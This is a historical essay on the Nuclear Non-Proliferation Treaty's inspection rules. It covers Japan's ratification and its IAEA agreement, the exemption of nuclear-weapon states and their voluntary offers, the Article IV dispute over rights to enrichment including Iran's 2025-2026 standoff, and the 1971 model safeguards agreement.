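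Other opponents did not want to lose a "free hand" to build nuclear weapons later. The ministry called this freedom an illusion, because Japan had its Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which it would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country, and its neighbours would react badly to any change. An option that Japan could not realistically use would give it no leverage. But the ministry also pointed out that Japan could withdraw from the treaty if it ever could not ensure its security without nuclear weapons. In saying so, it offered reassurance to people who wanted to keep the option and conceded that joining would not remove it entirely.

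Some of the ministry's own diplomats may have sympathised with them. According to Kyodo News' *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear* (2010), West German documents describe a February 1969 meeting in Hakone where Japanese officials hinted at acquiring nuclear arms. The Foreign Ministry later investigated and could not completely rule out that its officials had made some of the remarks.

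The Communist Party objected that the treaty would perpetuate Japan's "subordination to the United States". The ministry recorded this charge but did not answer it directly in either paper, and the memorandum's appeal to Japan's need for American enriched uranium was unlikely to reassure the Communists. The government was also sensitive to the same charge from its own side. In the summer of 1973 the United States wanted a joint statement by President Nixon and the prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, to mention Japan's intention to ratify. The Japan Times, citing declassified papers, reports that Japanese officials refused because the ruling Liberal Democratic Party was divided over the treaty and Japan would seem to have given in to American pressure. In public the government was saying that the nuclear powers had to make progress on disarmament first, but the declassified papers suggest that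 it was really trying not to upset the party's hawks, some of whom wanted Japan to have nuclear weapons.

Inspection explains only part of Japan's delay in ratifying the treaty. Japan ratified two and a half years after it reached an agreement in principle with the IAEA, and the ministry had written in January 1975 that even satisfactory terms would not settle the question of ratification without a wider political decision.

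### Ratification and the 1977 agreement

Japan deposited its ratification on 8 June 1976, more than six years after signing. It signed its agreement with the IAEA on 4 March 1977, and the agreement came into force on 2 December. If the eighteen months ran from the day of ratification, this was six days before the deadline.

The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* and its protocol answer most of the objections that Japan had raised since 1967:

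- On equality with Euratom, the IAEA must give Japan treatment "not less favourable" than it gives other states or groups of states. The guarantee holds only while Japan's national system is as independent and technically effective as theirs.
- On the burden of inspection, the two sides agree an estimate of the IAEA's effort at each plant, and this is normally a maximum. Japanese and IAEA inspectors visit at the same time. A joint committee reviews how the arrangement is working.
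- On secrets, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs and must protect what it learns. It can examine especially sensitive plant designs in Japan, without taking copies to Vienna.
- On the inspectors themselves, Japan must consent to each one. If repeated refusals would impede inspection, the IAEA's board can take up the matter.
- On hindrance to industry, inspection must avoid hampering Japan's economic and technological development or interfering unduly in the running of plants.
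- On the older agreements, the IAEA suspends the safeguards it had applied under them.

The provisions on secrets and hindrance follow the IAEA's 1971 model agreement, which the ministry thought fully reflected Japan's position. Japan's particular gain was the protocol, whose promise of treatment "not less favourable" covers later concessions as well as those Euratom already had. Japan would therefore not have to negotiate again each time another country got better terms.

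The arrangement is also more open to the charge of self-inspection than Euratom's was. A Euratom inspector in a German plant might be Belgian or Italian, but the national inspectors in a Japanese plant work for the Japanese government. Under the protocol, IAEA inspectors do their routine work by observing these officials whenever that is enough. They can do more in cases agreed beforehand, or when they find it "essential and urgent" for unforeseeable reasons. The agreement also preserves the IAEA's right to make independent measurements. The protocol's requirement of "functional independence" was presumably meant to keep the Japanese inspectors at some distance from the industry they were checking.

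## Why were the nuclear-weapon states exempt from inspection?

The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and there could be no treaty without Soviet participation. The exemption also had some logic, since inspectors look for diversion of nuclear material to explosives, which the nuclear-weapon states were free to make. Many non-nuclear states were not satisfied with either reason. To win them over, the United States and Britain offered in 1967 to open civil plants to IAEA inspection voluntarily. France, the Soviet Union and China eventually did the same.

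### Nothing to divert

The weak inspection article in the first American draft applied to every party, so it might have brought the nuclear-weapon states under inspection too, as Shaker points out. He writes that the Americans began to favour inspecting only the non-nuclear states early in 1966, when they realised that the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. If he is right, the exemption was due more to the Soviet refusal than to any argument about diversion.

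Moscow firmly refused inspection, as Foster told both the NATO allies and Japan in the spring of 1967. The U.S. Department of State's summary history concludes that nothing more could then be done about the charge of discrimination if there was to be a treaty. The American documents record the refusal more fully than the reasons for it. But Moscow also resisted inspection on its own territory in the talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, so it probably objected to foreign inspectors in general.

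The argument about diversion is still a good one. A country with military reactors and enrichment plants does not need to take material from a power station to make bombs, and would not violate the treaty if it did. Goldschmidt thought that inspections of such a country's civil plants would be "devoid of practical value". They would also take inspectors away from countries that had promised not to build a bomb. In March 1967, according to the U.S. Department of State's history, Foster pointed out that the IAEA had only 12 inspectors.

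However, the argument leaves out imports. Brazil worried that nuclear material bought from non-nuclear states for peaceful purposes might be used by a nuclear-weapon state's military. This would not breach the treaty, but the seller would unwillingly contribute to another state's arsenal. From the mid-1960s, Canada required safeguards on its uranium exports, including those to nuclear-weapon states, to ensure that they were used peacefully.

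Senator Pastore's 1966 proposal would have required safeguards on exports to every country, but the American text of early 1967 exempted exports to the nuclear-weapon states. Shaker suggests that the exemption was meant to let the nuclear powers keep importing uranium from countries such as South Africa without outside interference, and to let the United States and Britain continue their unrestricted cooperation in civil nuclear energy.

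The argument also assumes that the nuclear-weapon states will go on making material for bombs. Inspectors had little to verify at their plants while production was unlimited, but they could have verified an agreed halt. In 1969 the United States suggested that the IAEA could do this, and argued that it would put the nuclear-weapon states under the same system as everyone else. The Soviet Union replied that ending production would not contribute to disarmament.

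### One rule for everyone

India and Brazil led the states that objected on principle. By Shaker's account, they wanted inspection of all nuclear activities in the nuclear-weapon states, including military ones. India also wanted the treaty to end the production of material for weapons. From this point of view, the argument that the nuclear-weapon states had nothing to divert did not justify the exemption. They had nothing to divert because the treaty let them keep making bombs, which was what India and Brazil objected to.

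The demand for equal inspection was consistent, but no nuclear power was going to accept it, and India's later conduct raises some doubt about how much it wanted equal inspection. In 1978 Canada proposed a United Nations resolution on a verified end to the production of fissile material for weapons. It had in mind a treaty under which the IAEA would inspect nuclear and non-nuclear states alike. American officials had expected such a proposal to make India more willing to accept inspection. To their surprise, India joined the Soviet Union in objecting that ending production of the material could not be separated from ending production of the weapons.

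India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so by then it had its own reasons to avoid inspection. But it was asking for a stricter measure than Canada's, as it had in the 1960s. The episode suggests that equal inspection alone would not have satisfied India, though it does not prove that the earlier complaint was insincere.

Other governments agreed that the nuclear powers should be inspected too, but gave up on this early. Shaker describes a group of states that realised the nuclear powers would never accept inspection and concentrated instead on equal treatment among the non-nuclear states. In practice, this meant opposing special terms for Euratom.

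### The same burden for competitors

The industrial countries made a narrower demand. They wanted inspection of civil plants in the nuclear-weapon states, because those plants belonged to their competitors. In November 1967, Switzerland asked the Geneva committee's chairmen for inspection of these plants "to maintain equality in the conditions of competition between States". Italy, Canada, West Germany and Japan made similar arguments.

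Sweden proposed that all nuclear exports be put under safeguards and that the nuclear-weapon states help to bring their civil plants gradually under inspection. Shaker groups this proposal with the commercial demands, although a rule on all exports would also have addressed Brazil's worry. The two chairmen quietly set the proposal aside.

A nuclear power could grant what the industrial countries were asking for without giving up any weapons. How much they would have gained is less clear, since the concession would have protected none of their own secrets and inspection was a light burden on an ordinary reactor. When West Germany's science minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, complained of discrimination in March 1967, Foster told him that two men had needed only two days to inspect the American Yankee reactor. Foster meant to reassure him, but the light burden also helps explain why the Americans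 could offer so readily to share it, though fuel plants would have been a harder test of their willingness.

In a note of 21 November 1967, West Germany went beyond commercial arguments and proposed that states refusing safeguards should not share in the rights that went with them. Fisher advised Rusk that the Soviet Union would clearly find this unacceptable and that France would take it as a provocation.

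### The American and British offers

On 21 February 1967 ACDA proposed that the United States invite the IAEA to inspect its peaceful nuclear activities, hoping this would make compulsory safeguards easier for other countries to accept. Two weeks later, Fisher wrote in a draft memorandum for President Johnson that an offer would help calm allied fears about industrial espionage and harm to peaceful nuclear programmes. Senator Pastore and Congressman Chet Holifield, both members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, supported the idea.

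In 1966 the United States offered to let the IAEA inspect the reprocessing plant at West Valley, partly to help the agency develop its methods and train its inspectors.

In March the Americans asked Britain to join them. They told the British that they would exclude plants from inspection only for military and security reasons, but that they would also exclude uranium enrichment plants to keep the technology from spreading. This was a substantial exclusion, because West Germany would have to admit inspectors to any enrichment plant it built, while competing American plants would not.

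Rusk set out the offer in a letter to Willy Brandt on 17 April and sent a similar one to the Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani. The United States was prepared to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities if this would help to get an effective inspection article into the treaty. There were two conditions:

- The United States would announce the offer only after the two chairmen had submitted a draft treaty with an effective inspection article.
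- The offer would take effect only when inspection under the treaty began in the non-nuclear states.

Three days later Foster told the NATO allies about the offer, and the British representative, Lord Chalfont, said his government would make one too.

Johnson kept the second condition but not the first. Rusk had described an offer that would follow an agreed article, but Johnson made the offer on 2 December 1967, while Article III was still blank in the official drafts. He announced that the United States would accept inspection of all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance".

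Britain followed on 4 December. Goldschmidt credits the British statement to Prime Minister Harold Wilson, but Shaker and the U.S. Department of State's history attribute it, probably correctly, to Frederick Mulley, the minister responsible for disarmament. Shaker notes that the statement did not specify IAEA safeguards. This may have left room for inspection by Euratom, which Britain was trying to join.

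The Soviet Union made no such offer, and according to Goldschmidt it declared that it would not do so under any circumstances. In the 1970s it joined the United States and Britain in agreeing to report its exports and imports of nuclear material to the IAEA, but this did not require it to admit inspectors.

### What the offers changed in the negotiation

The clearest effect was on Canada. In February 1967 the Canadians complained that they would be at a commercial disadvantage if their competitors escaped inspection, but indicated that American and British acceptance might satisfy them. In September they told NATO that they would reconsider their objection if the two governments made a public commitment. By then they accepted that the Soviet Union would not change its mind.

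The announcement pleased West Germany and Italy but did not change their positions on Article III. The Italian president, Giuseppe Saragat, welcomed it at once, and Brandt called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". On 5 December Fisher told Johnson he hoped this reaction would lead both governments to view Article III more favourably. At the NATO meeting the next day, neither government had changed its position, and West Germany asked for an assurance that safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory.

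Still, the offers probably mattered more than those votes suggest. Brandt could cite them to critics at home, and in its statement on signing the treaty in 1969, West Germany treated them as vital to equal opportunities for its industry.

In 1968 the conference of non-nuclear states urged the nuclear-weapon states to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA. At the treaty's first review conference, in 1975, several countries, especially industrial ones, were still asking for inspection of all civil plants in the nuclear-weapon states. Seven years after the treaty opened for signature, neither offer was in effect. The United States had first wanted to see how many countries would join the treaty and make their own agreements. Both governments then preferred to wait for Euratom to settle its terms with the IAEA.

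### The five agreements

Britain signed an agreement with Euratom and the IAEA on 6 September 1976, and it came into force on 14 August 1978. The IAEA's board approved the American agreement in September 1976, but it did not take effect until December 1980.

France had made no promise in 1967 and was not a party to the treaty. It signed an agreement in July 1978, which came into force in September 1981. This was fairly easy because Euratom already inspected French civil plants.

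The Soviet agreement took effect in June 1985 and the Chinese one in September 1989. Shaker, writing before either, had thought China extremely unlikely ever to accept inspectors. ACDA had argued in 1967 that compulsory inspection elsewhere would put pressure on the Soviet Union to accept it at home. The agency may have been right, but the pressure took about 17 years to have that effect.

These agreements are called voluntary offers because the state decides what to open. Goldschmidt compares such a state to a traveller with the right to tell customs officials which of his suitcases to examine. The comparison is fair, but it leaves out the second stage, in which the IAEA chooses which of the offered plants to visit. Shaker reports that the agency was expected to pick a representative number of the American plants, at least at first. Goldschmidt doubted that it would spend much money or manpower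 on the task. He was closer to the truth, since the agency has inspected only a small share of the plants on the five states' lists. This is a sensible use of its budget, for the same reason that the exemption made sense.

The offers did little to address the commercial complaint in practice. An American fuel company may receive the same inspectors as its German competitor, but it usually does not, whereas the German company has no choice. The offers answered the complaint better in principle, because American and British firms were now also subject to inspection. The Soviet refusal probably mattered less to this complaint because West Germany and Japan competed mainly with Western suppliers.

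The nuclear-weapon states' offers to accept inspection did little to answer the objection in principle. These states still decided for themselves what to keep closed for national security, and Article III still did not require them to admit inspectors. India and Brazil had asked for inspection of military plants as well, which none of the five has offered.

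## Was access to peaceful technology the price of inspection?

The non-nuclear states never got equal inspection of the nuclear powers, but they did get promises about civil nuclear energy. These promises were only loosely a trade for accepting inspection and renouncing the bomb, though diplomats often describe them that way. The treaty gave West Germany, Japan and Italy the assurance they mostly wanted, that it would not interfere with their industries. Poorer countries wanted help, but the promise they received was too vague to enforce.

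The treaty makes three separate promises:

- Under the first paragraph of Article IV, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II".
- Under the second paragraph, all parties undertake to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Those in a position to do so must also cooperate in developing peaceful uses, especially in non-nuclear states that have joined the treaty.
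- Under Article V, non-nuclear states share in any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions.

### How Article IV grew

The 1965 drafts had no article on peaceful uses. In the spring of 1967 the Americans added a guarantee of peaceful uses to their draft of the inspection article, the change that Foster described to Miki in Tokyo. By 24 August the guarantee had its own article, one paragraph long. It recognised the rights to use nuclear energy peacefully, to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information, and to contribute to other countries' development, but it did not oblige anyone to contribute.

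Mexico tried to change this on 19 September. Shaker recounts that it proposed splitting the paragraph in two, so that the right to nuclear energy would stand by itself. It also proposed giving the countries able to help a "duty to contribute". The Mexican delegate wanted "a true legal obligation", but admitted that it would be imperfect and general, and that its effect would depend on the will of the nuclear powers. It would also depend on what a government could legally give away, because private owners held patents on much of the knowledge.

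The suppliers objected even to this. Canada feared that countries would read "duty" as an obligation to meet every request. Britain thought some would expect to receive for nothing what others had worked hard to produce, and the United States found the wording too sweeping. The draft of 18 January 1968 kept Mexico's two paragraphs, but countries in a position to help now only had to "co-operate in contributing". Shaker considers this weaker than a plain promise to contribute.

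In early 1968 Nigeria twice proposed that the parties should undertake to "facilitate" the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, not just have a right to take part in it. Its delegate could not see how a country would use such a right if the countries with the technology had promised nothing. The Americans at first saw no need for the change, but the final text, settled at the United Nations in New York at the end of May, contains both the right and the undertaking. The American delegate there called the undertaking a commitment to action by the nuclear powers and all others able to contribute.

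In August 1967 Italy's foreign minister, Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers transfer set amounts of fissionable material to non-nuclear states at a reduced price, and that a United Nations fund support civil nuclear projects. Other delegations praised the plan, but the Geneva committee never seriously examined it. In February 1968 Italy asked more modestly for the article to protect the supply of nuclear material and equipment. The final text adds "equipment" and "materials" to the exchange but specifies no amount or price. In its resolution commending the treaty, the General Assembly went further and said that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear material, but the resolution is not part of the treaty.

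Romania wanted the right to apply "on a basis of equality" as well as without discrimination. Canada thought the phrase was redundant, and Romania dropped the proposal. Chile obtained the closing reference to the needs of developing areas.

### Freedom for the industrial countries

Goldschmidt considers Article IV a "cardinal" clause for West Germany, Japan and Italy. By his account, they were ready to renounce nuclear weapons only if they had complete freedom in the civil field, including every stage of the fuel cycle, even those that can produce material for a bomb. Brandt told the Bundestag in April 1967 that West Germany would accept nothing that hindered the peaceful use of nuclear energy, because the country's future as a modern industrial state depended on it.

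The two stages were enrichment and reprocessing. In the early 1970s the three American enrichment plants could produce about 17 million separative work units a year, compared with about 400,000 at the British plant at Capenhurst, so a country that built American-designed reactors was likely to depend on American fuel. Reprocessing was expected to supply plutonium for the fast breeders that West Germany hoped to sell. West Germany had another reason to value Article IV. Under Adenauer it had accepted a ban on making plutonium, or uranium enriched above 2.1%, as part of joining the Western European Union, a defence alliance. Goldschmidt writes that Bonn regarded Article IV as cancelling that ban.

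West Germany soon acted on this view. On 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT came into force, it signed a treaty with Britain and the Netherlands at Almelo to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which led to the company Urenco. Goldschmidt dates the signing to 5 March, but Shaker, who cites the published text, gives 4 March. No member of the Western European Union objected. This is good evidence of what governments thought Article IV allowed when it was new.

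Secret technology was harder to get. At the 1968 conference of non-nuclear states, Switzerland asked for technology that the nuclear powers had kept secret, especially on enrichment. It settled for a resolution inviting them to tell the IAEA regularly what they might be able to declassify. Shaker sees no apparent effect from the resolution. He gives more credit to the centrifuge project, which seems to have prompted the United States in October 1970 to show some readiness to share its older enrichment method with Western Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan.

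The industrial states also wanted the civil by-products of weapons research, and the treaty's preamble says that these should be available to everyone. Switzerland and Nigeria would have preferred an obligation in the main text, though its absence may have made little difference. Dean Rusk called the industrial benefit "infinitesimal". That claim suited the American case, but Sweden's delegate also said that reactor research no longer needed knowledge from weapons work.

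### Aid for the poorer ones

The eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee asked in August 1966 for more help with atomic energy in developing countries. Few of these countries could use a right to enrich uranium. They needed training, technical advice, money, and reactors small enough for their power grids. At the 1968 conference, Egypt warned that developing countries might become a nuclear market like the old semi-colonial ones, selling raw materials to the advanced states and buying back finished products.

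The non-nuclear states at the conference also did not all want the same thing. Latin American countries sponsored a resolution that proposed, among other things, a fund of fissionable material at the IAEA. Seventeen states abstained, among them Canada, Japan and most of Western Europe. Shaker suspects they had realised that the nuclear powers would not be the only ones paying.

The nuclear powers were careful about what they had promised. The US Atomic Energy Commission told the Senate that Article IV would not require the United States to start costly new programmes or meet every request.

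Some aid followed the treaty. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Goodman calculates that this is about 50% more than inflation, population growth and the agency's larger membership would explain. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department for 30 years, credits the treaty with part of the growth because donors gave extra money for projects in states that had joined it. That seems fair, although the IAEA's programme is older than the treaty and also serves countries outside it. The sum is small compared with the cost of a single power reactor. Over the same period, nuclear power spread from six countries to more than 30, mostly through agreements between governments and contracts between companies.

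### The explosions nobody ordered

In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and open mines. The treaty bans non-nuclear states from having explosives for these purposes because the American and Soviet governments saw no technical difference between them and bombs. Brazil twice tried to amend Article IV to include a right to peaceful nuclear explosives.

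Article V offered non-nuclear states peaceful nuclear explosions as compensation. They could request an explosion through an international body, and a nuclear-weapon state would carry it out while keeping control of the device. The charge for the device would be as low as possible and would exclude research costs.

In 1995 the treaty's members recorded that the IAEA had never received a request for a peaceful nuclear explosion. The United States had stopped its civil tests in 1973, and Western governments lost their enthusiasm for the idea after India's explosion of 1974. The radioactive debris also made nuclear digging more expensive than using ordinary explosives, as Henry Sokolski, an American critic of lax nuclear controls, points out in a collection he edited, *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Sokolski, 2010). The promise to share the benefits of such explosions turned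 out to be worth nothing, but in 1968 the two superpowers were still advertising those benefits, and giving them up looked like a real sacrifice.

### Did the promises buy inspection?

There is a reasonable case that non-nuclear states accepted inspection in return for access to peaceful technology. The 1965 United Nations resolution that set the terms of the negotiation called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The guarantee of peaceful uses was originally part of the inspection article. It is now in Article IV, and paragraph 3 of Article III still requires inspection to comply with it. Brandt and Goldschmidt both treated freedom to pursue civil nuclear work as a condition of West German membership.

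Walker (2020), who headed the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit, took a different view. In his note to a selection of British documents on the negotiation, he remarks on "how relatively little attention or concern the negotiators had for Article IV". The hardest issues for Britain were nuclear sharing in NATO, the basic prohibitions and the IAEA's role. His evidence comes from a nuclear power that expected to supply technology, so it may understate how much the article mattered to other states. Negotiators may also have cared about Article IV but discussed it little because its aim was not in dispute. Shaker found that everyone agreed the treaty should not hamper access to peaceful technology.

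The timing is harder to reconcile with the idea of a trade. Negotiators had settled Article III by 18 January 1968. In May, when the sponsors needed votes in the General Assembly, they added the undertaking to facilitate exchange, the references to equipment and materials, and the clause on developing areas. These additions may well have helped to win signatures, but they cannot have persuaded anyone to agree to the wording on inspection.

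A country could also buy the technology under safeguards without joining the treaty. The American secretary of state, William Rogers, told senators he did not think the treaty distinguished between signatories and other countries in nuclear cooperation. Until 1972, India and Pakistan were the only developing countries with working nuclear power stations. The stations were built with American and Canadian finance, and neither country has joined the treaty.

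At a conference in 1968, Pakistan proposed that only countries that had signed the treaty, renounced nuclear weapons in some other binding way, or accepted safeguards should receive nuclear assistance. The proposal seems to have been aimed at India, which called it discriminatory, and the conference reduced it to an appeal for access for students and scientists. After the treaty's first review conference in 1975, the United States began to favour members in its technical aid and in a yearly gift of nuclear material worth $50,000, but not in reactor sales, which were worth far more.

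On this evidence, Article IV helped make inspection acceptable to the industrial states, mainly by limiting what they gave up. They already had the right to build a civil industry, and the article reassured them that renouncing the bomb would not be read as renouncing enrichment. The poorer states received something closer to compensation for accepting inspection, but nobody had to specify how much would be provided or when.

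### Does the right include enrichment?

The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have argued about the omission ever since.

Those who read the right broadly point out that it belongs to "all the Parties" and covers "research, production and use". Its only stated limit is conformity with Articles I and II, which cover weapons and explosives, not enrichment plants. Goodman adds that American negotiators told other governments that enriching uranium and stockpiling the product were not prohibited if both were under safeguards. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968.

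Robert Zarate sets out the narrow reading in Sokolski's collection. His argument has three steps:

1. The preamble says that the "benefits" of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all. A country that receives reactor fuel has the benefit of enrichment without owning a plant, so it suffers no discrimination.
2. Articles I and II also forbid helping a non-nuclear state to make a bomb, and enrichment technology could be such help.
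3. Article III requires inspection that can verify peaceful use. If inspectors cannot reliably detect diversion from a type of plant, the treaty does not protect a right to that plant.

Zarate's model is Article V, which withholds a technology and offers its benefits instead. He also quotes the Burmese delegate, who said in March 1966 that a promise not to make nuclear weapons "would in effect mean forgoing the production of fissionable material".

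The comparison with Article V seems to weaken his argument, because it shows that the drafters could withhold a technology when they wanted to, and they did not withhold enrichment. Article III even provides for safeguards on special fissionable material "being produced" in non-nuclear states. The Burmese delegate's view was one of several in an open debate. A month earlier, Alva Myrdal of Sweden had compared the path to a bomb to a long ladder and asked on which rung it would be reasonable to block it, and the treaty blocks it near the top.

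The third step is stronger as a policy argument than as a reading of the treaty. A plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the work needed to make bomb material, so inspectors may have little time to raise the alarm. This is a reason to want a stricter treaty, but the stricter rule is hard to find in the existing text.

The American government has not gone as far as Zarate. *NPT Article IV* (Ford 2005), the official American statement to that year's review conference, said that the treaty was "silent" on whether states in good standing had a right to the full fuel cycle. Sokolski told Congress that Christopher Ford had tried and failed to get a stronger statement approved. In a later essay, Ford argued that the narrow reading was better but conceded that the wording of Article IV did not rule out the broader one.

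Suppliers have a stronger case when they refuse to sell. Article IV commits parties only to the "fullest possible" exchange, and the negotiators rejected amendments that would have specified rights to fuel-cycle technology or duties to supply fuel. A state that meets its other obligations may build an enrichment plant under safeguards, but no other state has to help it.

### What the suppliers held back

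India's nuclear explosion in 1974 led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1977 guidelines went beyond the treaty's rule on exports and called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States went further when President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing at home in April 1977 and a 1978 law required other countries to renegotiate their nuclear agreements with Washington.

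Shaker thought the exporters' aims legitimate but found their behaviour hard to reconcile with Article IV. The exporters had written the guidelines in secret and without the developing countries, and he thought they wanted to deny those countries certain technologies whatever the treaty said. In 1979 the non-aligned states, meeting in Havana, complained of "monopolistic policies". Goodman sees little evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights, and the suppliers argue that controls make trade easier because sellers worry less about misuse. Both men have a point, since the controls do not seem to have stopped many countries from getting reactors, but they were designed to make enrichment and reprocessing harder to acquire, the technologies that the industrial states had been anxious to keep available to themselves.

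In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed to stop sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. In return, countries that gave up these technologies would get reliable fuel at a reasonable price. Ford told the 2005 conference that more than 170 members had already decided they did not need these technologies. But Australia, Canada, South Africa and Argentina, among others, were unwilling to give up the option, and some governments suspected an attempt to take away a right. A few years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its rules so that members could sell to India, which had tested nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty.

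### Iran and the 2026 review conference

Iran claims a right to enrich, and says that sanctions and attacks on its plants have violated that right. Goodman answers that the case depends on the treaty's other articles. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had done undeclared nuclear work, and in 2005 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards obligations. Even on the broad reading of Article IV, a state that hides its work from inspectors cannot rely on the article for protection. The narrow reading would matter more to countries such as Japan and Brazil, whose governments also believe they have a right to enrich.

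The board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites for 12 days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that Iran had just declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Article IV covers how states may interpret the treaty, not military attack, so Iran's complaint fits better under the law on the use of force. Several leaders of the Pugwash movement of scientists take that view in the movement's collection *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), writing that attacks on safeguarded plants violate the United Nations Charter. In the same collection, Cesar Jaramillo warns that such attacks may persuade other states that nuclear restraint leaves them vulnerable.

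The collection appeared in April 2026, just before a review conference scheduled for April and May in New York, and described the prospects of a positive outcome as slim. The two previous conferences, in 2015 and 2022, had ended without an agreed final document, the second because Russia blocked criticism of its seizure of Ukrainian nuclear plants. Goodman expected Iran to raise the attacks as a breach of Article IV, and the United States to resist references to climate change and the UN's development goals. He advised delegates to quote the treaty's words on peaceful uses without elaborating, since no other text could win consensus, and to spend their time on practical aid.

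The dispute over access continued in Vienna, where the IAEA's board demanded on 10 June that Iran admit inspectors and account for its near weapons-grade uranium. The board did not refer the case to the Security Council then, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026), but it did so in September, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* records. Tehran blamed the standoff on American and Israeli aggression and warned that the resolution would hasten the "ultimate collapse" of the non-proliferation system, according to *Iran slams IAEA resolution* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster.

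By mid-November inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. Their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran cited security concerns and an American reward offer for information about its nuclear programme. The IAEA had not seen the Isfahan enrichment plant either. It did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

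## How did the 1971 inspection rules limit what inspectors could do?

Article III left almost all the details of inspection to the agreements that non-nuclear states would negotiate with the IAEA. In 1970 and 1971 a committee in Vienna wrote a model for these agreements, known as INFCIRC/153. The model gives the IAEA the right to verify all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. But it confines routine visits to agreed points in each plant, caps the time inspectors can spend there and leaves the everyday accounting to the state. West Germany and Japan could accept inspection on these terms, but the terms gave inspectors little chance of finding a plant that a government had not declared.

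### Writing the rules before the main states had joined

The IAEA's board created the committee in April 1970, a month after the treaty came into force. Nearly 50 states took part in its 82 meetings between June 1970 and 10 March 1971, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971). They settled every difficult point without a vote.

Any member of the IAEA could join the committee, so governments that had not ratified the treaty, or had refused to sign it, helped write its inspection rules. In *Safeguards*, a collection of five negotiators' accounts, Werner Ungerer (1971), who represented West Germany in Vienna, describes how the members divided. States that had ratified the treaty and had little nuclear industry wanted to finish quickly, because most of them had to conclude their agreements by the end of February 1972. Some other governments would have been content with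 the IAEA's existing rules. States with large nuclear industries had signed but made ratification depend on the result. Those that had not signed mainly wanted to avoid paying for the inspections.

The states with large industries had leverage because they owned most of the plants worth inspecting. In *The IAEA Enters a New Era* (1971), a secret memorandum written as the committee finished, the CIA expected more than half of all inspections to take place in the more advanced non-nuclear states. Rules that satisfied only the governments that had already ratified would have left the IAEA with little to inspect. Ungerer thought that failure in the committee would have made ratification difficult, if not impossible, in a number of countries. Bunn, on the American side, agrees that delaying ratification gave Euratom's members enough bargaining power to protect their position in the new rules.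 Japan added to the pressure by announcing that it would not finish its own talks with the IAEA or ratify until the Euratom states had done so, and it later kept to that order.

But the holdout states did not get everything they asked for. Japan proposed to abolish unannounced inspections and to stop the IAEA from stationing inspectors in countries with large plants. It also wanted inspectors to check seals and instruments that the state had installed, instead of installing their own. The committee accepted none of these proposals. The United States obtained inspections at 24 hours' notice for the most sensitive plants, with inspectors continuously present where necessary. West Germany and Japan would have preferred longer notice, but the CIA reports that assurances elsewhere in the text mollified them. They probably also needed an agreement in order to keep their foreign fuel supplies.

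Disagreement over who would pay for inspection nearly undid the compromise. The IAEA expected its safeguards budget to grow from $1.8 million in 1971 to $5.7 million in 1975. The developing countries refused to pay more than 16.9% of it, and France would not join the financial arrangement. Governments that objected to the cost therefore had reason to keep inspection small, as did those that disliked inspection itself. The board approved the last part of the model on 20 April 1971.

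### Secrets, designs and unwelcome inspectors

The rules fill 116 paragraphs of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Several deal with the fear of espionage that West German industry raised in 1967.

Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not publish what it learns or pass it to anyone except its own board and safeguards staff, who get only what they need for their work. Even summary figures about a country's nuclear material can be published only if the board and the country agree. This protects firms, but it means a worried neighbour has to trust the IAEA's conclusions without seeing the measurements behind them. That weakens one of the main American arguments for compulsory inspection, that it would let neighbours reassure one another.

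Paragraph 8 sets two limits that Japan's agreement later included. The IAEA may ask for only the minimum information it needs, and a state can require the agency to study especially sensitive designs on the state's premises, as long as the designs remain available there.

Paragraph 46(b)(iv) is less conspicuous but may have helped industry more. Inspectors divide a plant into "material balance areas" and can measure what enters each area, what leaves it and what is inside. A state may ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. That step is then treated much like the closed box that engineers at Karlsruhe had proposed.

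Paragraph 9 preserves states' right, in place since 1961, to refuse any inspector. Under paragraph 85, the IAEA sends the state a proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to reply. The state can also withdraw its consent later. The IAEA's board can act if repeated refusals impede inspection, but the rules set no specific number of refusals.

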